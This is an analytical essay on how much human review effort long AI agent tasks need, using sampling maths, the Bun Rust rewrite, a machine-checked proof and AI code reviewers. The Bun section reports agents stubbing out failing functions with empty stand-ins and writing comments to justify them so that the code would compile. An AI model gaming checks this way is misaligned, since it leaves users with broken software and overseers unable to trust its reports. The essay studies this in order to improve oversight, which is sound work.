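The new design left the yield at 54 percent and made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Unlike in the coding experiment, participants spent almost as long on the wrong answers they missed as on those they caught (252 versus 271 seconds with the standard trace). The time limit probably narrowed this difference.

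Many participants checked an answer by doing the task themselves in the browser. That is practical when a task takes a few minutes, but not when someone has delegated a week of work. Participants also struggled to judge whether the agent had looked everywhere it should have. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete. Omissions in a long report cause the same problem.

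Longer runs have longer traces, and an error may lie far from where its effects appear. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18 percent of the way through the run, and the visible failure followed after a median of another 67 percent of the run. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents seldom acted on it. A careful human reader could in principle have caught these errors, but someone who read only the last few steps would usually have missed where they began.

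Reading everything soon becomes impractical. Wang and colleagues excluded seven traces of more than 200,000 characters, saying that nobody could read them in one pass. Reading 200,000 characters, or roughly 33,000 words, takes close to three hours at 200 words a minute. The data are therefore missing the longest runs, which would be most informative about week-long tasks.

### The missing experiment

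None of these studies varies the length of the work and measures both how long people take to review it and what share of the errors they find.

| Evidence | Size of the work | Working time measured? | Errors known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies of agents' pull requests | Mostly under 324 changed lines | No | No |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 0.5 to 100 hours of expert work | Yes, but published only as an average | No |
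| Dissanayake and colleagues | One function | Yes | Yes |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Web questions that people checked in about four minutes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers also measure length in two ways that may not agree. The pull request studies count lines, while GDPval counts the hours a professional would need. An agent might change only ten lines in a debugging task that would take a professional a week, or write 20,000 lines in another week-long task. The ten lines take three minutes to read at 200 lines an hour, but judging whether they fix the problem could mean retracing much of the investigation. An experiment would have to vary both measures to find out which one determines review effort.

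METR's time-horizon tests already provide most of what such an experiment needs, including automatic scores for most of the agents' attempts. Researchers could give reviewers these attempts without the scores, let them take as long as they liked, and record how long they took and whether they accepted the right ones. Reviewers would face mistakes that agents actually made instead of planted errors. The automatic scores are imperfect, though, and a reviewer who rejected a passing attempt because the code was unmaintainable would count as wrong.

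## When can checking cost less than reading everything?

Checking code or a document can take less effort than reading all of it when people can read something smaller instead, such as a random sample, test results, the statement of a theorem or an AI reviewer's findings. A sample or a theorem statement can stay the same size while the full work grows a thousandfold. Each shortcut leaves a different part of the work unchecked, and none suits every kind of defect.

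### Sampling and the rule of three

Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether more than 1 percent of the citations in a very long report are wrong. If a share *p* of them is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen citations are all correct is about

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1 percent of a report's citations are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 4.9 percent chance of containing no errors. A reviewer who checks 300 random citations and finds no errors can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below 1 percent. For a sample of *n* citations with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n* at the same confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. The formula doesn't include the total number of citations, so the sample needn't grow with the report.

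The table uses the earlier figure of 9.5 minutes per citation. The last column assumes the report contains a single disastrous citation, such as one that gives the wrong legal deadline.

| Citations in the report | Time to check all | Time to check 300 | Wrong citations at a 1 percent rate | Chance that the 300 include the disastrous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 95 hours | 47.5 hours | 6 | 50 percent |
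| 6,000 | 950 hours | 47.5 hours | 60 | 5 percent |
| 60,000 | 9,500 hours | 47.5 hours | 600 | 0.5 percent |

For the smallest report, 235 citations would be enough, because the sample is a large share of the total.

The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. A reviewer who notices only 60 percent of errors and finds none in 300 items can only conclude that the error rate is below about 1.7 percent, and would have to find none in 500 items to lower that bound to 1 percent. Even for a reviewer who notices every error, one error in the sample of 300 raises the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent, and three errors raise it to about 2.6 percent. If the agent then corrects its work, the reviewer has to draw a new sample, because every item in the old one has already been checked.

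Sampling also requires items that can be checked individually. A reviewer can check one citation without reading the others, but someone who read 300 random lines of the shop's code would almost never discover that refunds ignore discounts. Sampling can't find omissions either, because a missing country isn't on the list to sample from.

### When one defect is enough

A low error rate is a good standard when each error does limited damage and doesn't affect the rest of the work. If an agent translates 6,000 product descriptions and 40 come out badly, the other 5,960 are unaffected. A low error rate isn't enough for code in which one wrong line lets customers order for free.

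If there is exactly one fatal defect among *N* items, a random sample of *n* items catches it with probability *n*/*N*. To have a 95 percent chance of catching it, the reviewer has to check 95 percent of the items, so effort again grows in proportion to size. If there are ten fatal defects, any of which would lead the reviewer to reject the work, checking 26 percent of the items gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. But a report ten times longer with the same number of defects still takes ten times as much checking.

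Reviewers can do better if they know where dangerous errors are likely to be. Suppose 20 of the 6,000 citations concern legal deadlines. Checking all 20 takes a little over three hours, and the reviewer can sample the rest. This approach can miss a dangerous error in a citation that looks harmless.

### Accepting a million lines on the strength of tests

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript outside a browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents running Anthropic's model Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he decided to accept the result. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he isn't a neutral judge.

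The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Reading them at 200 lines an hour would take about 2,700 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. The change that Sumner merged added just over a million lines, which would take about 5,000 hours. He relied mainly on other evidence; reading at that speed for 16 hours on each of the 11 days would have covered 3.5 percent of the change.

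| Evidence | What it covered | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Bun's existing test suite | About 60,000 tests with 1.4 million separate checks on Linux, and similar numbers on macOS and Windows | Behaviour that nobody had written a test for |
| The Rust compiler | Several kinds of memory error that had plagued the Zig version | About 4 percent of the Rust code, in blocks marked "unsafe" |
| AI reviewers | Every line, by two Claude reviewers that saw the change but not the author's reasoning | Defects that both reviewers missed |
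| Sumner's own reading | The translation guide, the agents' output as they worked, and "a lot of the code" beside the original | Probably most of the lines |

Sumner relied most on the tests, which were written in TypeScript, so the same suite could run against both versions. He merged the change only after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He also confirmed that the tests were running and that the agents hadn't deleted or skipped any. That check takes about the same time for a thousand lines of code as for a million.

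Sumner spent much of his time reviewing the process that produced the code. When he asked the agents to make the code compile, some replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. He added a rule telling the AI reviewers to reject such comments, and the workarounds stopped within hours. One such correction can fix thousands of lines, including lines no person has read.

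By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line inside a debugging check also updated a list of files. Rust removes such checks from the version that users install, so the list was no longer updated there, and automatic page reloading broke for some web developers. A person comparing the two versions could easily have missed this.

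Careful reading might have caught another regression. The agents had set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment marking the number as a placeholder. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit. More than a million checks had passed because none involved that many filenames.

Developers write tests for cases they have thought of, so passing tests don't bound the failure rate users will see. If the 1.4 million checks were a random sample of what users do with Bun, the rule of three would bound that rate at about two in a million. Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a record of passing tests may not show whether the tests exercised the behaviour that matters.

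The count of 19 is also early, because the new version was still a preview in July, eight weeks after the merge. One large product, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, was already using it. Sumner says that Claude Code had run on the Rust version since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, found the unreleased version's number in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the first part of that claim.

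After the merge, the team started feeding machine-generated inputs to Bun's parsers around the clock. By July, this testing had run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review. The team could also focus its reading on the unsafe blocks, which the compiler can't fully check. These contain about 27,000 of the roughly 780,000 lines of Rust. Reading them would take 135 hours, compared with 3,900 for all the Rust code, although whether an unsafe block is correct can depend on the code around it.

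Translating a program suits this approach unusually well, because the old program defines correct behaviour and its developers had already spent years writing the tests. Someone who asks an agent for a new program starts without such tests. If the agent writes them too, a person has to judge whether they check the right things, and the number of tests needed grows with what the program does.

### Machine-checked proof

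For proofs, the part that people have to read can stay tiny however long the proof gets. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted much shorter versions, also written with Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the theorem statements in the shorter versions are identical to those in the original.

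| Version | Lines | Time to read at 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 85,000 hours |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 1,500 hours |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 380 hours |

Nobody had to read any of them in full to accept the result. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the original the day after its release, on four grounds: the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and the proof is valid. Computers did nearly all the work of checking the last three, and only the first required people to read and judge.

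That statement is a single line in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. In ordinary notation, it claims that for every complex number *s*,

if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1, and *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is ½

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function. A reader has to check small points, such as why the formula uses *n* + 1. Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so −2(*n* + 1) gives −2, −4, −6 and so on, the zeros that the hypothesis leaves out. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it overlooks this detail and allows *a*, *b* and *c* all to be 0.

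Readers also have to trust the definitions behind the statement, especially the definition of ζ. Specialists had checked these definitions before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added the theory of the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. The proof also covers a generalisation to related functions, which needed four more statements. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, those four statements and the final theorems take up two of the original's 175,187 files.

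A computer then had to confirm that the 17 million lines prove this statement and not a different one with the same name. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and imports from Mathlib, and two independent tools matched it against the theorem that Alpöge's code proves. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a further check showing that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. An unnoticed extra assumption could make any statement provable.

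The checking program can also have defects. In 2026, developers found a bug that could have let Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, accept a false one. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the response, which included adding four alternative kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, given standard set theory. Several kernels accepted the Riemann proof, including con-leche, which took just over three minutes on a large computer. If the proof were false, all of them would have to have wrongly accepted it.

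People therefore read about the same amount for 76,000 lines as for 17 million, a scaling exponent of zero. But the proof doesn't have to be understandable, so people who want to know why the theorem is true still have to read a great deal. Rubinstein's guide to it, written with the help of AI models, was 265 pages long by 22 November and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it didn't prove outright.

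### When the statement is long

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is easy to check partly because Mathlib already contained its definitions. Xena gives two examples where most of the definitions were missing. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced that its AI system had formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of definitions are essential to the statement of that theorem.

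At 200 lines an hour, those definitions would take 50 and 28 hours to read, and mathematical definitions probably need slower reading than ordinary code. As of November, the blog's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it, since a wrongly written statement is likely to be false and so impossible to prove.

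Skipping the theorem statement can be a serious mistake. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is one of the paper's corollaries. Someone who checked only that the code compiled would have wrongly believed that it verified the proof of the conjecture.

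Software tends to resemble the classification more than the Riemann hypothesis. A full statement of what the online shop should do would grow with its features, and a person would have to read all of it.

### AI reviewers and the size of the change

An AI reviewer can read every line, so people have to read only what it reports. Anthropic introduced such a tool in March 2026 and runs it on nearly all its own pull requests. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) breaks down the tool's findings by pull request size.

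| Size of the change | Share with at least one finding | Average number of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 lines | 31 percent | 0.5 |
| Over 1,000 lines | 84 percent | 7.5 |

The large changes had 15 times as many findings but at least 20 times as many lines, so they had fewer than 7.5 findings per thousand lines, compared with more than 10 for small changes. As with the reviews at Cisco, the drop doesn't show that the reviewer misses more in large changes, and Anthropic gives no figure for missed defects.

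Engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect, which suggests few false alarms, although they might have ignored some wrong findings without marking them. The tool leaves approval to people.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) measured misses and false alarms together, using 150 changes and five AI models. The table gives the F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for the best model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

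| Lines in the change | Number of changes | F1 score | Where the bugs came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 92 | 0.657 | Planted |
| 10 to 50 | 10 | 0.800 | Nearly all planted |
| 50 to 150 | 34 | 0.070 | Real projects |
| Over 150 | 14 | 0.043 | Real projects |

Kumar and colleagues' data can't show that size is the dominant predictor of the score, as they claim, because all the changes under 10 lines contained planted bugs and all those over 50 lines came from real projects. Their table therefore mostly compares two kinds of test. Among the real changes, the score fell only from 0.070 to 0.043. The answers for those changes are also unreliable, because a program treated the places a bug fix had changed as the bugs, and some fixes included formatting and unrelated tidying.

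The researchers also ran two of the models on a benchmark of 50 real pull requests, for which people chose 136 comments that a good reviewer should make. Haiku made 56 of them, or 41 percent, along with 116 other comments that counted as false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 30 of them, with 55 false alarms. Some of the false alarms may be real problems that people missed. Stronger models have come out since, and the benchmark results aren't broken down by pull request size.

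False alarms largely determine how much human time an AI reviewer saves. The time a person spends judging its findings is

time = minutes per finding × defects present × share found ÷ share of findings that are correct

Suppose the 2,000-line discount change contains 100 defects, the AI reviewer finds 41 of them, and a person needs five minutes to judge each finding. If about a third of the findings are correct, as for Haiku on the benchmark, the person has to judge about 126 findings. That takes 10.5 hours, slightly longer than reading the whole change at 200 lines an hour. If 99 percent are correct, the person has to judge about 41, which takes 3.4 hours. In both cases, a person who reads only the findings will miss the other 59 defects.

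The formula also shows that an AI reviewer reduces the constant *a* but doesn't by itself change how effort scales. A change ten times larger with the same density of defects produces ten times as many findings to judge. The exception is when the AI reviewer finds a smaller share of the defects in larger changes. People then spend less time, but only because it misses more.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might expect, because they tend to miss the same things. In 19 of the 150 changes, none of Kumar and colleagues' five models found anything. Giving a reviewer more to read can also make its reviews worse. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), by Deepak Kumar, eight models that saw only the change found 15 to 31 percent of the issues that human reviewers had raised in 350 pull requests. All eight did worse with a prompt containing extra information about the surrounding code than with a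 shorter one containing a summary.

In documents and spreadsheets too, people who check only the points on which repeated attempts disagree can miss errors. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt tasks from banking, law and consulting ten times each and compared the answers. Even when all ten attempts gave the same value, it was wrong 34 percent of the time.

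When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right in 74 percent of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47 percent. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a tool in which the same model checks the claims against the source files, including those on which every attempt agrees. This raised average scores by about six points over a single attempt. The tool also records the evidence for each change and lists the claims it couldn't settle. These records give a human reviewer a place to start but don't show which of the other claims are wrong.

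## What would it cost to review an eight-hour or forty-hour agent task?

Task lengths here are the hours a skilled person would need, as in METR's measurements. At 200 lines an hour, reading the code once takes roughly two hours for an eight-hour task and nine for a forty-hour task. Both figures rest on a guess about how many lines such tasks produce, and one reading finds only some of the defects. Reviewing until an average of half a defect remains would take about six hours for the shorter task and forty for the longer one, which is as long as doing the longer task by hand. Whether delegating saves time also depends on how often the agent succeeds and how much time a failure wastes.

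### How much code does a week of work produce?

Project cost models such as COCOMO II can convert task hours into lines. Solving their formula, effort = *a* × size^*E*, for size gives

size = (effort ÷ *a*)^(1/*E*)

If effort grows as code size to the power *E*, and *E* is 1.1, a task five times as long produces 5^(1/1.1), or about 4.3, times as much code. With COCOMO II's exponent of 1.15 for large projects, it produces about 4.1 times as much. An agent working alone has nobody to coordinate with, so the amount of code it writes may grow almost in proportion to hours.

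Coding benchmarks are a better guide to the starting size than COCOMO II. The COCOMO II formula gives about 30 lines for eight hours and 120 for forty, but it describes whole projects, including their design and management. For *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), annotators estimated how long it would take to resolve 1,632 issues from open source projects in seven languages. The table shows the average number of lines in the fixes, with Python tasks added for comparison.

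| Language | Up to 15 minutes | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1 hour or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5 | 14 | 56 |
| JavaScript | 5 | 16 | 92 |
| Java | 12 | 36 | 246 |
| C | 16 | 37 | 381 |
| Go | 27 | 50 | 239 |
| TypeScript | 8 | 74 | 807 |
| C++ | 25 | 204 | 764 |
| Rust | 319 | 114 | 629 |

Longer tasks had longer fixes in every language except Rust, where some quick tasks involved large, repetitive edits. If the middle group took half an hour on average and the longest group three hours, fix length grew as time raised to a power between 0.74 (C++) and 1.33 (TypeScript). If the longest group took two hours, the range is 0.95 to 1.72. The exponent of 0.91 implied by *E* = 1.1 is possible but far from certain. Annotators may also have judged the time partly by the length of the fix, which would make the link between time and fix length look stronger than it is.

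The size of a solution varies widely from task to task. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) lists the sizes of 13 fixes that annotators thought would take an experienced developer under 15 minutes. Twelve had ten lines or fewer, and one had 163. Size also varies with the kind of work. In *RealSWE* (2026), bug fixes averaged 82 lines and new features averaged 187. Solutions are much larger in benchmarks meant to resemble long projects, averaging 768 lines in *SWE-Journey* (2026), compared with 14 in SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier benchmark. These figures come without any estimate of human hours.

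If a person writes 50 lines an hour in an eight-hour task, they produce 400 lines. Multiplying that by 4.3 gives about 1,730 lines for the forty-hour task. If the tasks in the middle column took half an hour, people wrote from 28 lines an hour in Python to about 400 in C++, so 50 is towards the low end.

### Reviewing 400 and 1,730 lines

The table estimates the review effort for these sizes in several ways. The rows with exponents are all based on an assumed two hours for the smaller change and differ only in how fast the time grows.

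| Assumption about review time | Eight-hour task | Forty-hour task | Share of the forty hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as slowly as at Lucent (exponent 0.2) | 2 hours | 2.7 hours | 7 percent |
| One reading at 200 lines an hour (exponent 1) | 2 hours | 8.6 hours | 22 percent |
| Exponent 1.2 | 2 hours | 11.6 hours | 29 percent |
| Exponent 1.5 | 2 hours | 18 hours | 45 percent |
| Exponent 2 | 2 hours | 37 hours | 93 percent |
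| Leaves half a defect on average | 6.1 hours | 40 hours | 100 percent |

The first row is a guess that people would read the larger change at about 650 lines an hour. In the second row, the reviewer catches 60 percent of the defects in both changes, using the simple model from earlier sections. At 20 defects per thousand lines, that leaves about three in the smaller change and 14 in the larger one. The last row uses the formula for a fixed number of residual defects, with the same defect density.

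The 20-page report with 60 citations took an estimated 10.3 hours to check. If a person would need forty hours to write that report, checking it adds about a quarter to that time, but if a person could write it in eight, checking takes longer than writing.

Line counts don't help with tasks such as a week of debugging that ends in a ten-line fix, so the rest of the estimate relates review time directly to the hours the task would take a person.

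### When does delegating save time?

The break-even rule that Patwardhan and colleagues used for GDPval extends to tasks of any length. Suppose a person would need *h* hours for a task, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and reviewing its work takes *R* hours. If the person redoes failed work by hand, the model's own time is negligible and the reviewer always judges correctly, delegating saves time only if

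*R* < *p* × *h*

An agent that succeeds half the time saves time only if the review takes less than half as long as the task. Now suppose that review takes 0.25 × *h*^*b* hours, so that a one-hour task takes 15 minutes to review. A quarter is close to the 27 percent that GDPval's graders averaged. With *p* = 0.5, the condition becomes

0.25 × *h*^(*b* − 1) < 0.5, or *h* < 2^(1/(*b* − 1))

| Exponent *b* | Delegating saves time below | Review of eight-hour task | Time saved | Review of forty-hour task | Time saved |
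|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any length | 2 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 1.1 | 1,024 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 14.5 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 1.2 | 32 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour | 20.9 hours | −0.9 hours |
| 1.5 | 4 hours | 5.7 hours | −1.7 hours | 63 hours | −43 hours |
| 2 | 2 hours | 16 hours | −12 hours | 400 hours | −380 hours |

With an exponent of 1, review always takes a quarter as long as the task, so delegating saves time at any length. With 1.2, delegating saves time on the eight-hour task but just fails to on the forty-hour one. The largest figures mean only that nobody should attempt such a review, since someone facing 400 hours of checking could do the forty-hour task independently and compare the results.

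For small exponents, the break-even length is sensitive to the other numbers because the formula raises them to a high power. If a one-hour task takes 18 minutes to review instead of 15, the break-even length for an exponent of 1.1 drops from 1,024 hours to about 165.

The break-even also depends on whether the exponent applies to hours or to lines. If lines grow as hours to the power 1/1.1, review effort that grows as lines to the power 1.1 is exactly proportional to hours. An exponent of 1.2 on lines becomes 1.09 on hours, which moves the break-even from 32 hours to 2,048. If review effort is only mildly superlinear in lines, reviewing code might therefore never take as much effort as writing it. With an exponent of 1.5 on lines, the break-even is still only about seven hours.

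### Success falls as tasks get longer

No agent succeeds half the time at every length. With a 50 percent horizon of forty hours, the working week that Faisal reports, and an 80 percent horizon a fifth as long, METR's S-shaped curve gives

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*h*/40)^0.86)

An agent with this curve succeeds on 80 percent of eight-hour tasks, 50 percent of forty-hour tasks and 20 percent of 200-hour tasks. With *b* = 1.5, the higher success rate on eight-hour tasks means that delegating one saves about 0.7 hours instead of losing 1.7.

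The falling success rate also limits how long a task can be before delegating it stops saving time, even if review time grows only linearly with task length. If review always takes a quarter of the task's length, delegation stops saving time once *p* drops below a quarter, at about 143 hours.

A failed attempt may still contain useful work, as much of GPT-5's losing work in GDPval did, and this pushes the limit the other way. If repairing a failure takes a share *f* of the task's hours, the condition becomes

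*R* < (1 − (1 − *p*) × *f*) × *h*

When *p* and *f* are both one half, review can take up to three-quarters as long as the task. The table shows how each change alone moves the break-even point.

| Exponent *b* | *p* fixed at 0.5, failures repaired in half the time | *p* falling with length, failures redone in full |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 143 hours |
| 1.1 | 59,000 hours | 70 hours |
| 1.2 | 243 hours | 37 hours |
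| 1.5 | 9 hours | 10 hours |
| 2 | 3 hours | 4 hours |

Repairs could also take longer than starting again if the person first has to work out what the agent did. In that case *f* is above 1 and the limits shrink.

The success curve is the weakest part of this calculation at forty hours. In March, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and warned that its results depended heavily on which kinds of task happened to be common at a given length. The lengths of the longer tasks in the November update are estimates. METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most months-long human tasks require collaboration, as METR (2026) noted in January.

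Success rates are probably lower for work that no program can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of employees. Such work is also the hardest to review, so *p* is low in the formula where *R* is high.

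In *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), an agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 81.7 percent when its change had one to four lines to 41.7 percent when it had more than 100. The effect of size was no longer statistically significant after the analysis controlled for outside measures of each task's difficulty, so size by itself may not lower the success rate. This is another reason to base the estimate on hours.

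### When the reviewer misses a failure

The break-even condition assumes that the reviewer recognises every failed attempt, but people in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues caught only 54 percent of wrong answers. Let *q* be the share of failed attempts the reviewer catches, and let *D* be the hours that a missed failure eventually costs. Delegating then saves time only if

*R* < *p* × *h* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) × (*D* − *h*)

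If *D* equals *h*, the last term is zero, because the person just does the work later. If cleaning up after a missed failure instead takes three times as long as the original task, then with *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.54, review can take only about 4 percent of the task's hours before delegating stops saving time. That is about 20 minutes for the eight-hour task and 100 minutes for the forty-hour one, far too little to read the code.

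When missed failures do serious damage, a review that catches 90 percent of failures can be worth up to 40 percent of the task's hours, or 3.2 hours for the eight-hour task and 16 for the forty-hour task. One reading of the forty-hour task's output fits within that limit, but it may not catch that many failures.

The calculation changes again if someone else has to deal with the failure. A contractor who hands the shop a broken checkout may never spend an hour on the refunds. With *D* at zero, missing failures appears to save time, so the contractor spends the least time by not reviewing at all. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this problem. In the model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while limited human time keeps the cost of verification high. The gap between the two widens most for long tasks, and companies find it "privately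 rational" to deploy work that nobody has verified. The argument is theoretical, and the widening gap follows from the assumption that human review speeds up much less than AI does. If better tests or AI reviewers cut the human time per task quickly enough, the gap need not widen.

### Trying again until the work passes

Instead of doing a failed task by hand, the person can run the agent again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the person reviews 1/*p* attempts on average, which takes *R*/*p* hours. This is less than *h* when *R* < *p* × *h*, the same condition as before.

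Review can account for most of the cost of long tasks in this setting, even though the time each review takes grows only linearly with task length. If reviewing an attempt takes 20 percent of the task's hours and the agent has a forty-hour horizon, the total cost depends heavily on how success declines beyond forty hours. The table compares three possibilities.

- The agent is equally likely to fail in every hour, so *p* = 0.5^(*h*/40).
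- The agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, so *p* = 0.5^((*h*/40)^0.7).
- Success follows METR's S-shaped curve, as above.

| Task | One review | Total review, constant risk of failure | Total review, falling risk of failure | Total review, METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.6 hours | 1.8 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 40 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
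| 80 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours | 49 hours | 45 hours |
| 160 hours | 32 hours | 512 hours | 199 hours | 138 hours |

All three curves produce similar estimates for tasks of up to forty hours. At 160 hours, reviewing takes more than three times as long as doing the task by hand if the risk of failure is constant, but slightly less time than doing it by hand on METR's curve. The break-even lengths, at which reviewing takes as long as doing the task by hand, are 93, 133 and 200 hours. Few measurements exist at these lengths, and METR listed the choice of curve among the main uncertainties in its results.

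Cheaper computing would not reduce the total cost much. Suppose the agent uses $18 of computing for every hour the task would take a person, and a reviewer costs $150 an hour. If review takes 20 percent as long as the task would take a person, it costs $30 per task hour, or just over 60 percent of the total. Free computing would cut the total by less than 40 percent. More attempts multiply both costs equally, so review's share is the same for tasks of any length. Review is the larger cost because of the assumed 20 percent, and at 10 percent computing would cost slightly more.

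Several of these assumptions make retrying look worse than it is. Rejecting a bad attempt is often faster than approving a good one, as with journal referees. If a rejection takes a quarter as long as an approval, total review time for the 160-hour task on METR's curve drops from 138 hours to 58. Automated tests can filter out some failed attempts before a person sees them. The person can also break the task into shorter pieces so that a failure wastes less work, although someone then has to check that the pieces fit together.

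Assuming that attempts are independent makes retrying look better than it is. An agent that misunderstood the request once will probably misunderstand it again. Similarly, the repeated attempts that Zhang and colleagues compared sometimes all produced the same wrong value.

### The case for linear human effort

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that human effort on delegated work stays proportional to the size of the task, however capable the agent. The argument treats a task as a series of *E* small decisions. A fixed share of them, ν, is new to the agent, meaning that it can't reliably predict what the person wants. Human effort *H* then has four parts: saying what is wanted, checking the output, correcting errors, and dividing the task into pieces. Each part costs a fixed amount per decision, so

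*H* = (ν + *c*ᵥ + *c*_c + *c*_d) × *E*

Here *c*ᵥ, *c*_c and *c*_d are the effort of checking, correcting and dividing. A better agent lowers these numbers, but *H* still grows in proportion to *E* unless all four are zero, in which case effort doesn't depend on the size of the task. Liang finds no intermediate case, such as effort that grows with the square root of the task's size. Adding people shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total hours.

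The model rests on five assumptions, and Liang considers what would happen if each failed.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The decisions are roughly independent | One general instruction settles many decisions, and effort may grow slightly more slowly than the task |
| Each decision is either new or routine | Some decisions are partly predictable, but effort stays linear |
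| Checking means inspecting a share of the output | Tests or proofs may make the cost of checking constant |
| The person knows what they want beforehand | The person has to react to partial results, so effort is at least linear |
| The agent doesn't learn during a task | The effort of giving instructions could grow only with the logarithm of the task |

Liang then simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions with four kinds of agent and fitted a scaling exponent to each.

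| Simulated agent | Scaling exponent | Human effort per decision (1 = no agent) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of decisions new | 0.999 | 0.38 |
| 30 percent new | 1.004 | 0.84 |
| 80 percent new | 1.002 | 1.99 |
| 30 percent new, more accurate and able to correct itself | 1.004 | 0.36 |

These exponents aren't evidence that human effort is linear. The simulation adds a fixed average amount of effort for every decision, so the exponent could hardly be anything but 1. Liang acknowledges that linearity "is assumed into the model". For the second agent, the effort per decision is 0.3 for instructions, 0.05 for checking and 0.49 for correcting errors, which adds up to 0.84.

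Liang also cites observations, including a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools while believing they were 20 percent faster. That trial is about the constant factor in human effort rather than the exponent, which sets how fast effort grows with task size. As Liang describes them, none of the cited studies measured how human effort grows from small tasks to large ones.

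The model rules out superlinear review because it assumes that checking a decision takes the same effort whatever surrounds it. Some work, such as comparing the checkout code with the refund code, involves pairs of decisions, so Liang's result holds only if the number of interactions per decision doesn't grow with the task. The model also counts effort for one delegated run that the person corrects along the way. For someone who discards failed runs and starts again, effort also grows with the rising number of attempts.

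### Checking during the task

Liang argues that the effort of correcting an agent grows linearly with the length of the task if a person checks its work at regular intervals. The agent's small errors accumulate, so the person steps in after a fixed number of decisions, and a task twice as long needs twice as many checks. But the total effort grows linearly only if each check covers just the work done since the last one.

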